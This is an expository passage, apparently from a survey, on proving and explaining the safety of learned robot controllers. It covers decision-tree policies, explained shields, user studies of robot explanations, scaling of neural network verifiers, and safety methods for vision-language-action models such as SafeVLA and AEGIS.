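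Bastani and colleagues compared how long it took to verify a decision tree and a neural network that both played Pong. For each of five game states, they computed how far the readings could change before the action changed. This took less than 3 seconds per state for the tree. For the network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

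The team also proved a property of whole runs, using a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle guards the bottom. The 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The team traced this to one part of the tree and added a check at the top that picks a safer action in that case.

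The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers games of any length because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. It assumes that the ball always keeps a minimum vertical speed.

The result for the cart and pole was weaker. A tree with one condition and two actions kept the pole up in every test run, but the safety proof covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion. Neither this kind of tree nor the network could bring the pole to rest, because the reward only required them to keep it from falling. To prove that the pole settles, the team had to train another tree from a different teacher, a classical controller.

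### A proof about the tree does not cover the network

Anyone can confirm by reading the toy tree that it turns left whenever *F* is at most 0.4 and *L* is at least 0.2. The network breaks this rule at *F* = 0.35 and *L* = 0.3, where it scores forward at 0.4 and left at 0.2, so the robot drives forward. The rule is therefore guaranteed only if the tree controls the robot.

A tree trained to imitate a network can also have faults that the network lacks. The original Pong network did not make the mistake that the solver found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. A tree used only to summarise a network can therefore hide some of the network's faults and suggest others that the network doesn't have. An engineer who wants to rely on the proof has to run the tree instead of the network and accept the tree's performance.

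### What the robot loses

For a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, VIPER's tree got a reward of 4,014, only 4% less than the network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their trees to 1,024 leaves. The trees did well on simple tasks but lost about half the reward on the two tasks that involve running or walking.

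| Simulated task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Driving up a hill | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They suggest that the limit on leaves caused the two large losses, and that the spacecraft network had overfitted, so a simpler policy did better.

The method then shrinks the trees by removing the nodes that the policy visits least, and puts nodes back if the average reward falls too far. This cut the pole-balancing tree to six leaves without hurting its performance. Such pruning is risky for a robot near people, because the robot's least-used branches may be the ones for emergencies. A branch that stops the robot when a child runs in front of it might be used once in a thousand runs, so removing it would barely change the average reward.

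Decision trees can also control real machines. In *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test*, Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues (2024) used trees to drive a motorised cart that had to swing up and balance an aluminium rod about a metre long. Trees trained only on runs by a neural network controller rarely got the rod upright. The researchers then had the network also give the action it would take in the states the trees reached, and added these examples to the training data. After seven rounds of this, the best tree earned an average reward of 7,595, compared with 7,139 for the network.

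That comparison probably makes the tree look better than it is. The network's average comes from 100 runs and the tree's from five, and the team used those same five runs to choose the tree from about a hundred candidates. The tree has 497 tests and 498 leaves, and each test compares a weighted sum of the readings with a threshold. A person could trace any one decision through at most ten tests, but would struggle to understand the policy as a whole.

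A decision tree with one fixed action per leaf also moves a robot less smoothly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that a neural network can hold a pole exactly upright but such a tree doesn't, and measures how often the force switches direction.

### Searching for a small tree directly

Imitation can produce a larger tree than the task needs, because a task may have several equally good policies and the teacher may have learned one that is hard to write as a tree. *SPOT* (2025) cites evidence that when a small tree can solve the task, optimising that tree directly can work better than copying a complicated policy.

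*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents dtPaynt, a program that looks for the best decision-tree policy of a given depth for a Markov decision process with known probabilities. A tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path. The program first computes the best policy without any limit on size, then uses a solver to check whether a tree of the allowed depth can represent it. If not, the program divides the possible trees into two groups and repeats the search in each. It discards a group if the best unrestricted policy for that group is no better than a tree it has already found.

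In one example, a robot has to leave a maze where each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a decision tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2, which has at most three tests, takes 13.3 steps, about 4% more, and most people would probably accept that for a policy they can remember.

The reduction in size can be much larger. In a model with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. In some tasks, it found an optimal policy that fits in a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy from the model checker Storm doesn't fit in one of depth 5.

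Some tasks have no good small tree. In a harder maze, the best tree that dtPaynt found in 20 minutes closed only 76% of the gap between random moves and the best policy. dtPaynt also needs a complete model with whole-number states, so it can't work directly with a robot's continuous sensor readings. Its trees may be small partly because the policy picks an action at random when a leaf names one that isn't available, which also makes the robot harder to predict.

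### Repairing a tree that fails

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to improve a decision-tree policy. The verifier tracks the set of reachable states step by step and splits it wherever it crosses one of the tree's tests, so that the tree assigns a single action to each piece. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, the program traces it back several steps to a region where the policy may still recover. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier regions, and the verifier then checks the retrained tree.

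For a cart that balances a pole, the average number of steps that the team could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. In a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. (The 60 runs include pruned and unpruned versions of the same trees, so they aren't independent.)

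Before these repairs, none of the pole-balancing trees with nearly perfect reward passed the full check, and the verifier could prove one of them safe for only 27 steps. That tree might balance the pole for longer, because the verifier's boxes can contain states that the cart never reaches. Both tasks are simple, and the proofs require an exact model without randomness.

### Explaining the shield instead

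The other strategy keeps the network and explains only the component that blocks its actions. The robot loses no performance because the network isn't replaced with a simpler policy, and the explanation describes a component that actually controls what the robot may do.

Shields also need explaining. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, describes a shield as "a sort of black box" to its user, who is not told why an action may be unsafe. It suggests replacing the shield with a decision tree, possibly one that blocks more actions than necessary.

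*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) leaves the shield unchanged and describes it with decision trees that match it exactly. The shield is a table that lists the allowed actions for every state in a model. A single tree for this table can become large because each leaf must contain only states with the same set of allowed actions, and five actions can form up to 32 such sets. The paper therefore splits the explanation into stages, first sorting states into four categories by how risky the available actions are.

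| Category | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All are within the threshold | Every action |
| Critical | Some are within it and some exceed it | Only the actions within it |
| Dangerous | All exceed it, but no accident has happened yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | The robot has already broken the safety rule | Nothing |

The program builds one tree in advance and two more when someone asks about a particular situation. Suppose a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle and a person asks why it may not keep its speed:

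- *The tree that classifies states* shows that the situation is critical, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
- *The tree that explains allowed actions* shows that only braking is permitted below 5 metres. At a greater distance, the vehicle could also keep its speed.
- *The tree of consequences* shows that keeping the same speed would bring the vehicle to within 2 metres, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

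The first two trees cover every state in the shield's model, whereas a CAPS graph covers only what happened in recorded runs.

### Why the robot may not go north

The tree of consequences is harder to build when outcomes depend on chance, because a forbidden action may lead to an accident only some of the time. The program models a robot that takes the forbidden action once and the safest available action at every later step. It then lists the paths that end in an accident, starting with the most likely, and stops when their combined probability exceeds the threshold. Finally, it merges paths that begin the same way.

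Rieder and colleagues demonstrate this on a frozen lake, a grid with holes. Each time the agent moves, it has a 5% chance of sliding in a different direction. At one position, the shield blocks the agent from moving north, and the paths in the tree have a total probability of 0.08 of ending in a hole, above the threshold of 0.075.

The true risk is at least 0.08, since the program leaves out any less likely paths once it has enough to justify the refusal. A person can check each path and add up the probabilities. The tree doesn't show why the threshold should be 0.075 rather than 0.1, which is a judgement for whoever set it. Like other per-step limits, the threshold doesn't cap the risk of a whole run.

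### How much smaller are the trees?

Rieder and colleagues built shields for simulated highway driving and for an aircraft that must follow a taxiway's centre line. The table lists the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in the trees.

| Task | Shield entries | Single tree | Tree that classifies states | Trees for allowed actions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
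| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

(For the largest task, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes: just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the others.)

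Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing the table with a tree. In the largest task, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting the tree into stages reduces the size by about another factor of five. But in three of the six tasks, the two smaller trees together have more nodes than the single tree.

Someone who asks about one situation needs to read only the tests along one path, not every node. If all the trees for the largest task were perfectly balanced, that path would have up to nine tests in the single tree and up to ten across the two smaller ones. The main advantage of the stages may be that a person who only wants to know whether the situation is critical can stop after the first stage.

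The trees also grow when dangers are close together. On frozen lakes where holes covered about 4% of the grid, the trees stayed small even for large grids, but they grew when holes covered 20%. A cluttered workshop would probably be more like the second case.

### Does a smaller tree mean a better explanation?

The size of the trees depends heavily on which tests they can use. Suppose a cart has ten speeds, from 0.1 to 1 m/s, and must be able to stop before it reaches a wall. Its stopping distance is different at each speed, so a tree that tests only speed and distance needs 19 tests to describe the rule. If an engineer supplies the test "is the stopping distance shorter than the distance to the wall?", the tree needs only that test.

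Rieder and colleagues rely on helpful tests of this kind, such as the distance to the nearest hole. They say another such test would drastically shrink the first tree in the largest highway task but would require more detailed knowledge of the problem. The published tree sizes therefore partly reflect how well the team understood each task. They plan to look for ways to generate the tests automatically.

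Node counts don't measure how well people understand a tree either. Ringer and Tokic point out that a large tree with clear tests may be easier to read than a small one with obscure tests. A driver would immediately understand "is there enough room to brake?", but most people would make little sense of a weighted sum of four sensor readings. Both teams leave user studies to future work, so their results show that the descriptions are short but not whether they help people.

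An explanation can also describe a shield perfectly and still be wrong about which actions are safe. In the largest highway task, the threshold was zero, so the shield should have prevented every crash. A few still happened during training because the shield's model did not quite match the simulator. Someone who checked the trees shortly before one of those crashes could have read that the car's next action was safe.

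## Do explanations help people judge and correct a robot?

An explanation can be short, correct and even proven, and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers test for several different benefits, and an explanation can provide one without the others:

- *liking*: people rate the explanation as clear or satisfying;
- *prediction*: people can tell what the robot will do next;
- *spotting a fault*: people notice that the robot is unsafe, or why it has stopped;
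- *repair*: people choose a change that fixes the problem;
- *calibrated trust*: people rely on the robot when it is right and step in when it is wrong.

How much people like an explanation is easiest to measure, because it takes only a questionnaire, but it is a poor guide to the explanation's other effects. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two summaries of how a group of agents divides up its tasks, a new one and a set of flowcharts. People answered more questions correctly with the new summary but only slightly preferred it, possibly because flowcharts were familiar.

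Repair also requires people to judge whether a change has worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studied this step by having participants give feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then assess its updated policy.

Calibrated trust is the hardest to measure, because an average can hide the cases that matter. In an invented example, a robot proposes 100 actions, 10 of which are faulty. Without explanations, a supervisor approves 72 of the 90 safe actions and 4 of the faulty ones, so 78 judgements are correct. With explanations, the supervisor approves 86 safe actions and 7 faulty ones, so 89 judgements are correct. Trust and average accuracy have both risen, but so has the number of faulty actions approved. A study can detect this only if it includes faulty actions and reports the judgements of them separately.

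### Explaining a failure to someone who has to fix it

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, most directly tested whether explanations help people correct a robot. They showed people a simulated robot that stopped partway through moving an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and asked them to identify the cause of each failure and suggest a solution. The robot followed a planned sequence of actions, not a learned policy.

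The first study recruited 80 people online and left out 10 who made no mistakes before they had seen any explanation. Each person first diagnosed six failures unaided, then twelve more with no explanation or with one of four kinds:

| What the explanation contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because something hides it from view. |
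| Failed action and previous action | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| All three | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something hides it from view. |

Explanations with context helped people identify the cause of a failure, compared with no explanation (p = 0.0012, which means that chance alone would produce such a large difference about once in 800 studies). This is unsurprising because these explanations state the cause. Context also helped people suggest the right solution (p = 0.007), which is a better test. The fullest explanation was most useful for failures inside the robot, which an onlooker can't see.

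In the second study, a neural network wrote explanations from the robot's recorded state in an office that was not in the network's training data. Among the 41 people studied, these explanations clearly helped people identify the cause. They also improved solutions, but this improvement was just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.060). The improvement with handwritten explanations was significant (p = 0.038).

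Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the handwritten ones. The study found no significant difference between them, but with only 12 to 15 people per group it could easily have missed one. The team trained ten versions of the network and chose the one that did best on the office scenes, so that version may do worse in a new building. On average, the ten versions got about 82% of the office descriptions exactly right. It would be useful to know what people did when the explanation was wrong, because a plausible but false cause could lead them to the wrong repair.

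### A developer's tool for a warehouse robot

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, Iucci (2021) worked on a policy that adjusts the speed of a simulated warehouse robot near people and obstacles. The policy multiplies the robot's current speed by one of twelve factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4.

Reward decomposition splits the reward into parts and shows how each part would change with each action. Here the five parts concern obstacles, speed, the goal, collisions and direction. In one case, the robot was turning quickly towards an obstacle and chose a factor of 0.9, although 0.4 would have earned more reward. A second tool answers questions such as "When do you speed up?" with sentences based on the robot's recorded behaviour.

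After training, the policy chose the factor with the highest immediate reward in 44% of decisions, up from 16% early in training. The other 56% were not necessarily mistakes, because choosing a lower immediate reward can lead to a higher total reward.

The thesis states that these methods "built trust in the robot's choices", but it includes no user study. Its results cover rewards, actions and sample answers. They do show that the tools helped a developer find weaknesses and refine the reward function. An earlier version of the policy nearly always slowed the robot down.

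### How xSRL exposes and repairs weaknesses

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) combines local and global explanations. The *local* explanation gives the future reward and future safety cost that two trained networks predict for an action in a particular state. The *global* explanation is a CAPS graph, the kind of map of recorded runs that Le and colleagues used to search for failures. xSRL adds the two predicted values to each node. If the robot has a separate safety policy, xSRL also labels each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision".

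A developer can use the graph to attack the policy:

1. Record 500 runs and build the graph.
2. Find the states where the policy's chosen action has a predicted risk above a threshold.
3. Run the agent another 500 times, and in some of those states replace its action with one from a policy trained to cause accidents.
4. Build a second graph and compare it with the first.

In a simulated navigation task, an attack that replaced half of the agent's actions in risky states reduced its safety score by about 72%. The score is the share of the maximum run length during which the agent acts safely. Because the attack forces actions on the agent, the result shows where interference does the most harm, but not how often the policy would fail without interference.

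The repair is a shield that replaces any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The replacement comes from a separate safety policy, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the original policy. Someone still has to train the safety policy and choose the threshold. The shield doesn't guarantee safety, because it relies on a learned risk estimate.

The team compared safety policies from two existing methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF. They also included SQRL, which trains for the task and for safety together and so changes the original policy. AdvExRL's policy protected the agent best.

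The graphs were not very accurate. They predicted the agent's action correctly 63% of the time without an attack, 43% under attack, and only 32% to 34% for the three protected agents. Shefin and colleagues say the error in the risk estimates was below 33.5%, but this is true only of the agent with AdvExRL's safety policy. The error for the other agents was between 43% and 63%.

### What 270 people learned from xSRL

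The user study had nine groups of 30 people, one for each combination of explanation (local, global or both) and protected agent. The participants were students and people recruited online, and they earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They watched videos of an agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection.

They then answered the same three questions about the unprotected agent and the protected one: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. Finally, they said which agent was safer.

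| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | People who picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% | 63 of 90 |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% | 76 of 90 |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 73 of 90 |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best. They report percentages without significance tests or effect sizes, but the numbers of answers allow a rough check. The combination's only advantage over the graph alone is 3.7 percentage points (10 of 270 answers). If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 points worse to 11 points better. The true interval is probably wider, because each person gave three of the answers. The graph's 12-point advantage over the local explanation for the unprotected agent is more convincing, with an interval of roughly 4 to 21 points on the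 same assumption.

Every group received an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the three explanations was better than just watching the videos. Participants may have been able to identify the safer agent from the videos alone, since they showed the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding.

The team also concludes that people understand an agent better when its safety policy is separate. When shown both explanations, people answered 81.1% of questions correctly for AdvExRL, 78.9% for RRL-MF and 72.2% for SQRL. The paper lists 40.2% for RRL-MF with the graph alone. This must be a misprint because no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives that percentage. A score of 61 out of 90, or 67.8%, would fit the average in the table above.

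One group's results are worrying for calibrated trust. Only 12 of the 30 people who saw the local explanation for AdvExRL recognised the protected agent as safer, fewer than expected from guessing. Yet the paper reports that 52.6% of that group's ratings were high-confidence. People in all groups also did worse on the unprotected agent, where a misunderstanding would matter more.

The study tested whether participants could make predictions and spot a fault, but not whether they could repair one. A program carried out the attack and added the protection, so participants never had to find or fix a weakness.

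### Testing explanations that come from model checking

People have tested at least one kind of explanation based on formal verification. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, explained why a team of simulated robots would not follow a plan that a user suggested. For example, a user might ask why robots I and II don't remove an obstacle before robot II fights a fire alone. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two tasks in that order, the program checks whether

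$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(\mathbf{F}(\tau_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\tau_2)\big) > 0,$$

where **F** means "eventually". A model checker searches for a matching path in a model built from recorded runs. If there is none, the program runs the policy some more and checks again.

If the method still finds no path, it compares the states in which the robots have completed a task with those in which they haven't. It reduces the difference to a short condition, for example, that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue a victim. It then fixes that part of the plan and repeats the check, so the final explanation covers every reason the plan fails.

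Because the model comes from recorded runs, "the robots cannot do this" means only that they didn't do it in any of those runs. Boggess and colleagues also claim that a positive answer is always correct, but the path behind it may join steps from different runs, as in a CAPS graph.

In a test, 88 people used the explanations to judge whether new plans would work. They got an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions right with the full explanations, compared with 0.6 with explanations adapted from an earlier method.

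That comparison strongly favoured the new method, because the older explanations gave only the first reason a plan failed, and some questions depended on the second. Suppose a plan fails because the robots remove an obstacle too early and because robot I goes to rescue a victim alone. Someone who learns only about the obstacle will probably approve a new plan that fixes the order but still sends robot I alone. Choosing at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure" would average 1.3 correct answers, so the partial explanations probably misled people, unless many chose "not sure".

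People rated the full explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions, but not for completeness, even though the older explanations left out information people needed. Ratings of how well the explanations conveyed the robots' reliability and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly either. The team suggests that a list of unmet conditions gives people little basis for judging those qualities.

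The experiment shows that complete explanations can help people predict what a group of robots will do. It doesn't show that an explanation helps more because it comes from a proof. Bassan and colleagues evaluated formal explanations by their size, running time and correctness, and Rieder and colleagues left user studies of their shield trees to future work.

### Does proof make people trust a robot?

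Salehi Fathabadi argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that proofs of safety consistently fail to make people trust robots. This position paper has no data of its own. It cites a survey in which only 44% of people were comfortable with businesses using AI, but that result isn't about robots with proven safety properties.

The paper also says that clinicians have been reluctant to accept formally verified medical robots. It cites two works for this and a related claim. *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI* (Salem and Dautenhahn, 2015) discusses robots that assist people socially in homes and healthcare, and whether people follow their suggestions. *Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues) introduces a collection of papers on the design and governance of ethical machines. Neither is presented as a study of clinicians using a verified robot, so the claim remains unconfirmed. It could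 still be true, because few clinicians can read a formal proof.

Salehi Fathabadi proposes that engineers verify trustworthiness as well as safety. An action would count as trustworthy if it were safe, predictable in its context and explainable to the particular user. A program could check these conditions once someone defined them precisely, but only studies with people can show whether users understand and predict the robot.

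More trust is not always better. A worker who is told only that an arm "is proven to stop before it touches you" may rely on it too much. If the worker also knows that the proof assumes a maximum speed for human movement, they have a reason not to lunge for a falling part while the arm is moving.

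## Can these methods keep up with larger robot models?

The TurtleBot policies that Amir and colleagues verified had two hidden layers of 16 units, which gives each policy 483 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the bowl" into movements. OpenVLA, an open-source model of this kind, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 14 million times as many as each TurtleBot policy.

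Verifiers are still far from able to prove anything useful about a whole network of that size. Some researchers therefore accept a high probability instead of a proof. Others train the model to break fewer rules, or prove properties of a much smaller component that corrects the model's commands.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest competition results. Eleven teams entered, up from the eight that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025, and α,β-CROWN came first again. The largest graphics processor available had 24 GB of memory, and the time limits for all the queries in a test set could total at most six hours. OpenVLA would not fit on that processor with its parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, because the parameters alone take up 28 GB.

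*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives the sizes of some networks from earlier competitions.

| Network | Size | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot policy | 32 hidden units, 483 parameters | 9 sensor and target readings |
| ACAS Xu aircraft adviser | 300 units | 5 readings |
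| Image classifier under uneven lighting | 45,000 units, 363,000 parameters | 16 numbers that describe the lighting |
| OpenVLA | about 7 billion parameters | camera images and an instruction |

The competition also includes larger networks. One of the 2026 test sets uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters in its standard form. But a network's size is little help in judging how strong a proof is unless one also knows the range of inputs the proof covers. If the inputs barely change, most ReLUs stay on one of their two linear pieces, so the verifier has few cases to check.

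For a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 units, the bounding method CROWN could guarantee the answer while every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.036. For a seven-layer photograph classifier, the limit was 0.002. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is half of one step in an ordinary 256-level image. (Photographs are also harder to classify than digits, and newer methods do better than CROWN.)

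Most vision-language-action models are transformers, which add another difficulty. Transformers multiply numbers computed from the input by one another and pass them through a smooth function called softmax. Unlike a ReLU, softmax can't be split into straight-line cases. α,β-CROWN can bound these operations, and the 2026 competition included vision transformers. The survey by Marzari and colleagues still lists transformer policies as an open problem, partly because their actions can depend on a history of varying length.

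### Why camera images are harder than distances

For the TurtleBot, "an obstacle is close ahead" meant that the front beam read between 13.5 and 18.5 cm. A robot with a camera needs a rule such as "do not move forward when a person is in the way", but nobody knows how to write "a person is in the way" as a simple formula over pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. A person's jacket can be the same colour as the wall behind it, and the same person produces very different numbers when the lighting changes or they move one step to the left.

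A temporal-logic requirement depends on a labelling function, which Manganaris and colleagues define as a map from each state to the basic statements that are true in it. A simulator can compute these labels from the objects' positions, but on a physical robot a program must get them from images.

Researchers often avoid this problem by checking local robustness. They start with one photograph $x_0$ and ask a verifier to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image $x$ with

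$$|x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pixel value } i.$$

This needs no definition of a person, because someone has already looked at the photograph to see whether it shows one. But it covers only slight variations of that photograph. Moving a dark sleeve by one pixel in front of a white wall changes some brightness values by nearly 1, about 500 times the limit of 0.002.

A proof can cover larger changes when a few numbers describe them, as with the 16 lighting values in the table. The colonoscopy policies also had a simple rule that a bright edge in their 4-by-4 image meant the wall was close. No comparably short description covers every person in every pose and set of clothes.

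An engineer could instead let a second network, a detector, define "person". The 2026 competition introduced a query format, VNN-LIB 2.0, that allows several networks in one query. The engineer could then ask whether there is any image in which the detector finds a person and the policy still moves the robot forward. Even if a verifier could prove that no such image exists, the proof would not cover people whom the detector misses.

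### What a 99% guarantee covers

In ordinary bound propagation, the limits on each unit get looser from layer to layer. PT-LiRPA estimates them by sampling instead. It runs random inputs from the chosen region through the network and records the lowest and highest value of each unit. After *n* samples, the chance that at most a share 1 − *R* of the region gives a value below the recorded minimum is at least

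$$1 - R^n.$$

With 300 samples and *R* = 0.99, the confidence is about 95%, by the same calculation as for a test record with no failures. PT-LiRPA then adds a margin for extreme values that the samples missed and computes linear bounds from the resulting ranges.

In a small example with two inputs, the network's true output lies between −33 and 18.9. CROWN gave limits of −42 and 24.3, while PT-LiRPA gave −34.9 and 24.3. In tests on seven image classifiers, with ten images for each, PT-LiRPA certified brightness changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. Randomized smoothing, an older probabilistic method, did better on one of the seven.

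The 99% means that if someone repeated the whole calculation many times with new random samples, at least 99% of the repetitions should give bounds that hold throughout the region. A weaker version of the guarantee allows exceptions in a small share of the region, counting every input in it as equally likely. Neither percentage is the chance that a robot will act safely during a day's work, because the images a robot sees in a real room aren't made by adding random noise to a photograph.

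The confidence also depends on the margin. Suppose a unit reaches its most extreme values in only one millionth of the region. The team's 350,000 samples would miss that part about 70% of the time, and the bounds would then be valid only if the margin were large enough. The formula for the margin assumes that extreme values follow a particular statistical pattern, which would be hard to confirm for a large network.

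Larger networks also need more certainty about each unit. To keep the total chance of error below 1% for 45,000 units, each with a lower and an upper limit, the chance of error for each limit has to be below about one in 9 million. Sampling makes larger networks more manageable, but scale is still a problem.

### Training a large model to break fewer rules

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used reinforcement learning to make vision-language-action models safer. They capped the expected cost of each kind of unsafe event at a limit $b_i$. A standard way to write this problem is

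$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(J_{c_i}(\pi) - b_i\big),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and $J_{c_i}$ the expected cost of type *i*. Each $\lambda_i$ works like a price on unsafe events. Training raises it while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

The robot worked in simulated homes, where it had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The homes contained five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had left the camera's view, fragile objects near the target, precariously balanced objects, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The simulator could detect violations directly, so the researchers didn't have to define them in terms of pixels.

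The table compares the result with FLaRe, which fine-tunes a policy for task success alone. The cost is roughly the average number of violations per run.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost, FLaRe | Cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

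Total violations across the three tasks fell by 84%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. But it still caused about eight violations per run in the hardest task. The team also set a generous limit, a fifth of FLaRe's violations, which allows 2.3 per run when the robot only has to find an object.

An average cost of 1.9 could mean about two small bumps in every run, or 190 violations in one run out of a hundred. Zhang and colleagues report that the worst runs became much milder. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) re-tests these policies with a stricter measure, which counts a run as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any violations. This measure is much closer to the requirement "always not collision".

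The improvement was sensitive to how the scenes looked. When the team changed the colours, the cost of the hardest task rose to 15.3. (The table with these results gives 9.0 for the unchanged scenes, not 8.1.) When the colours, lighting and materials all changed, the cost of finding an object was 3.2, above the limit used in training.

The choice of hazards in training also mattered. A policy trained in single rooms without the five hazards had a cost of 5.0 when finding objects, compared with 1.9 for the full method. None of the five hazards was a person, so these results give little reason to expect the robot to be careful around people. The team also ran a policy on a physical robot but did not report its success or violation rates.

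A newer method, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), reduces violations further. It trains a network to estimate which states are still safe, and trains the policy to pursue the task in those states and focus on recovery near unsafe ones. Across five sets of tasks, *ShieldVLA* reports an average safety cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's. The safety scores used in training come from a vision-language model, so the policy can also learn that model's mistakes.

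### A small safety layer around the large model

Constrained training leaves nothing in place to stop a bad command once the robot is running. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add a component that does this without retraining the large model. Their system, AEGIS, works in four stages:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to obstruct the arm.
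2. An object detector locates that object, and depth cameras measure its surface as a cloud of points.
3. A program encloses the points in an ellipsoid and the arm's gripper in another.
4. A solver makes the smallest change to the model's command that keeps the two ellipsoids apart.

The last stage uses a barrier function *h*, the gap between the ellipsoids. (It is positive when the arm is safe, the reverse of the sign in the cart example.) If $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the large model's command, the solver finds

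$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the gap changes. At a gap of 10 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 1 cm, it may approach at only 10 cm/s, and at zero it may not approach at all. This calculation takes about 0.36 milliseconds, and it involves none of the large model's parameters.

The team tested AEGIS on a simulated arm controlled by π0.5, a vision-language-action model. In each of 16 tasks, they placed everyday objects either near the target or directly in the arm's path. They ran each task 50 times with each placement, for a total of 1,600 runs.

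| Type of task | Runs without a collision, π0.5 | With AEGIS | Tasks completed, π0.5 | With AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied layouts | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied goals | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Varied objects | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| *Average* | *17.1%* | *68.9%* | *57.8%* | *67.5%* |

AEGIS often helped the arm finish its task, because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can block the target. Collisions didn't end a run, so some of the completed tasks include one. But on long tasks, the arm completed fewer runs with AEGIS. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS can push the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and the model may then fail to recover. Römer and colleagues found a similar problem with filters that steer an arm around obstacles.

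### When perception gets the scene wrong

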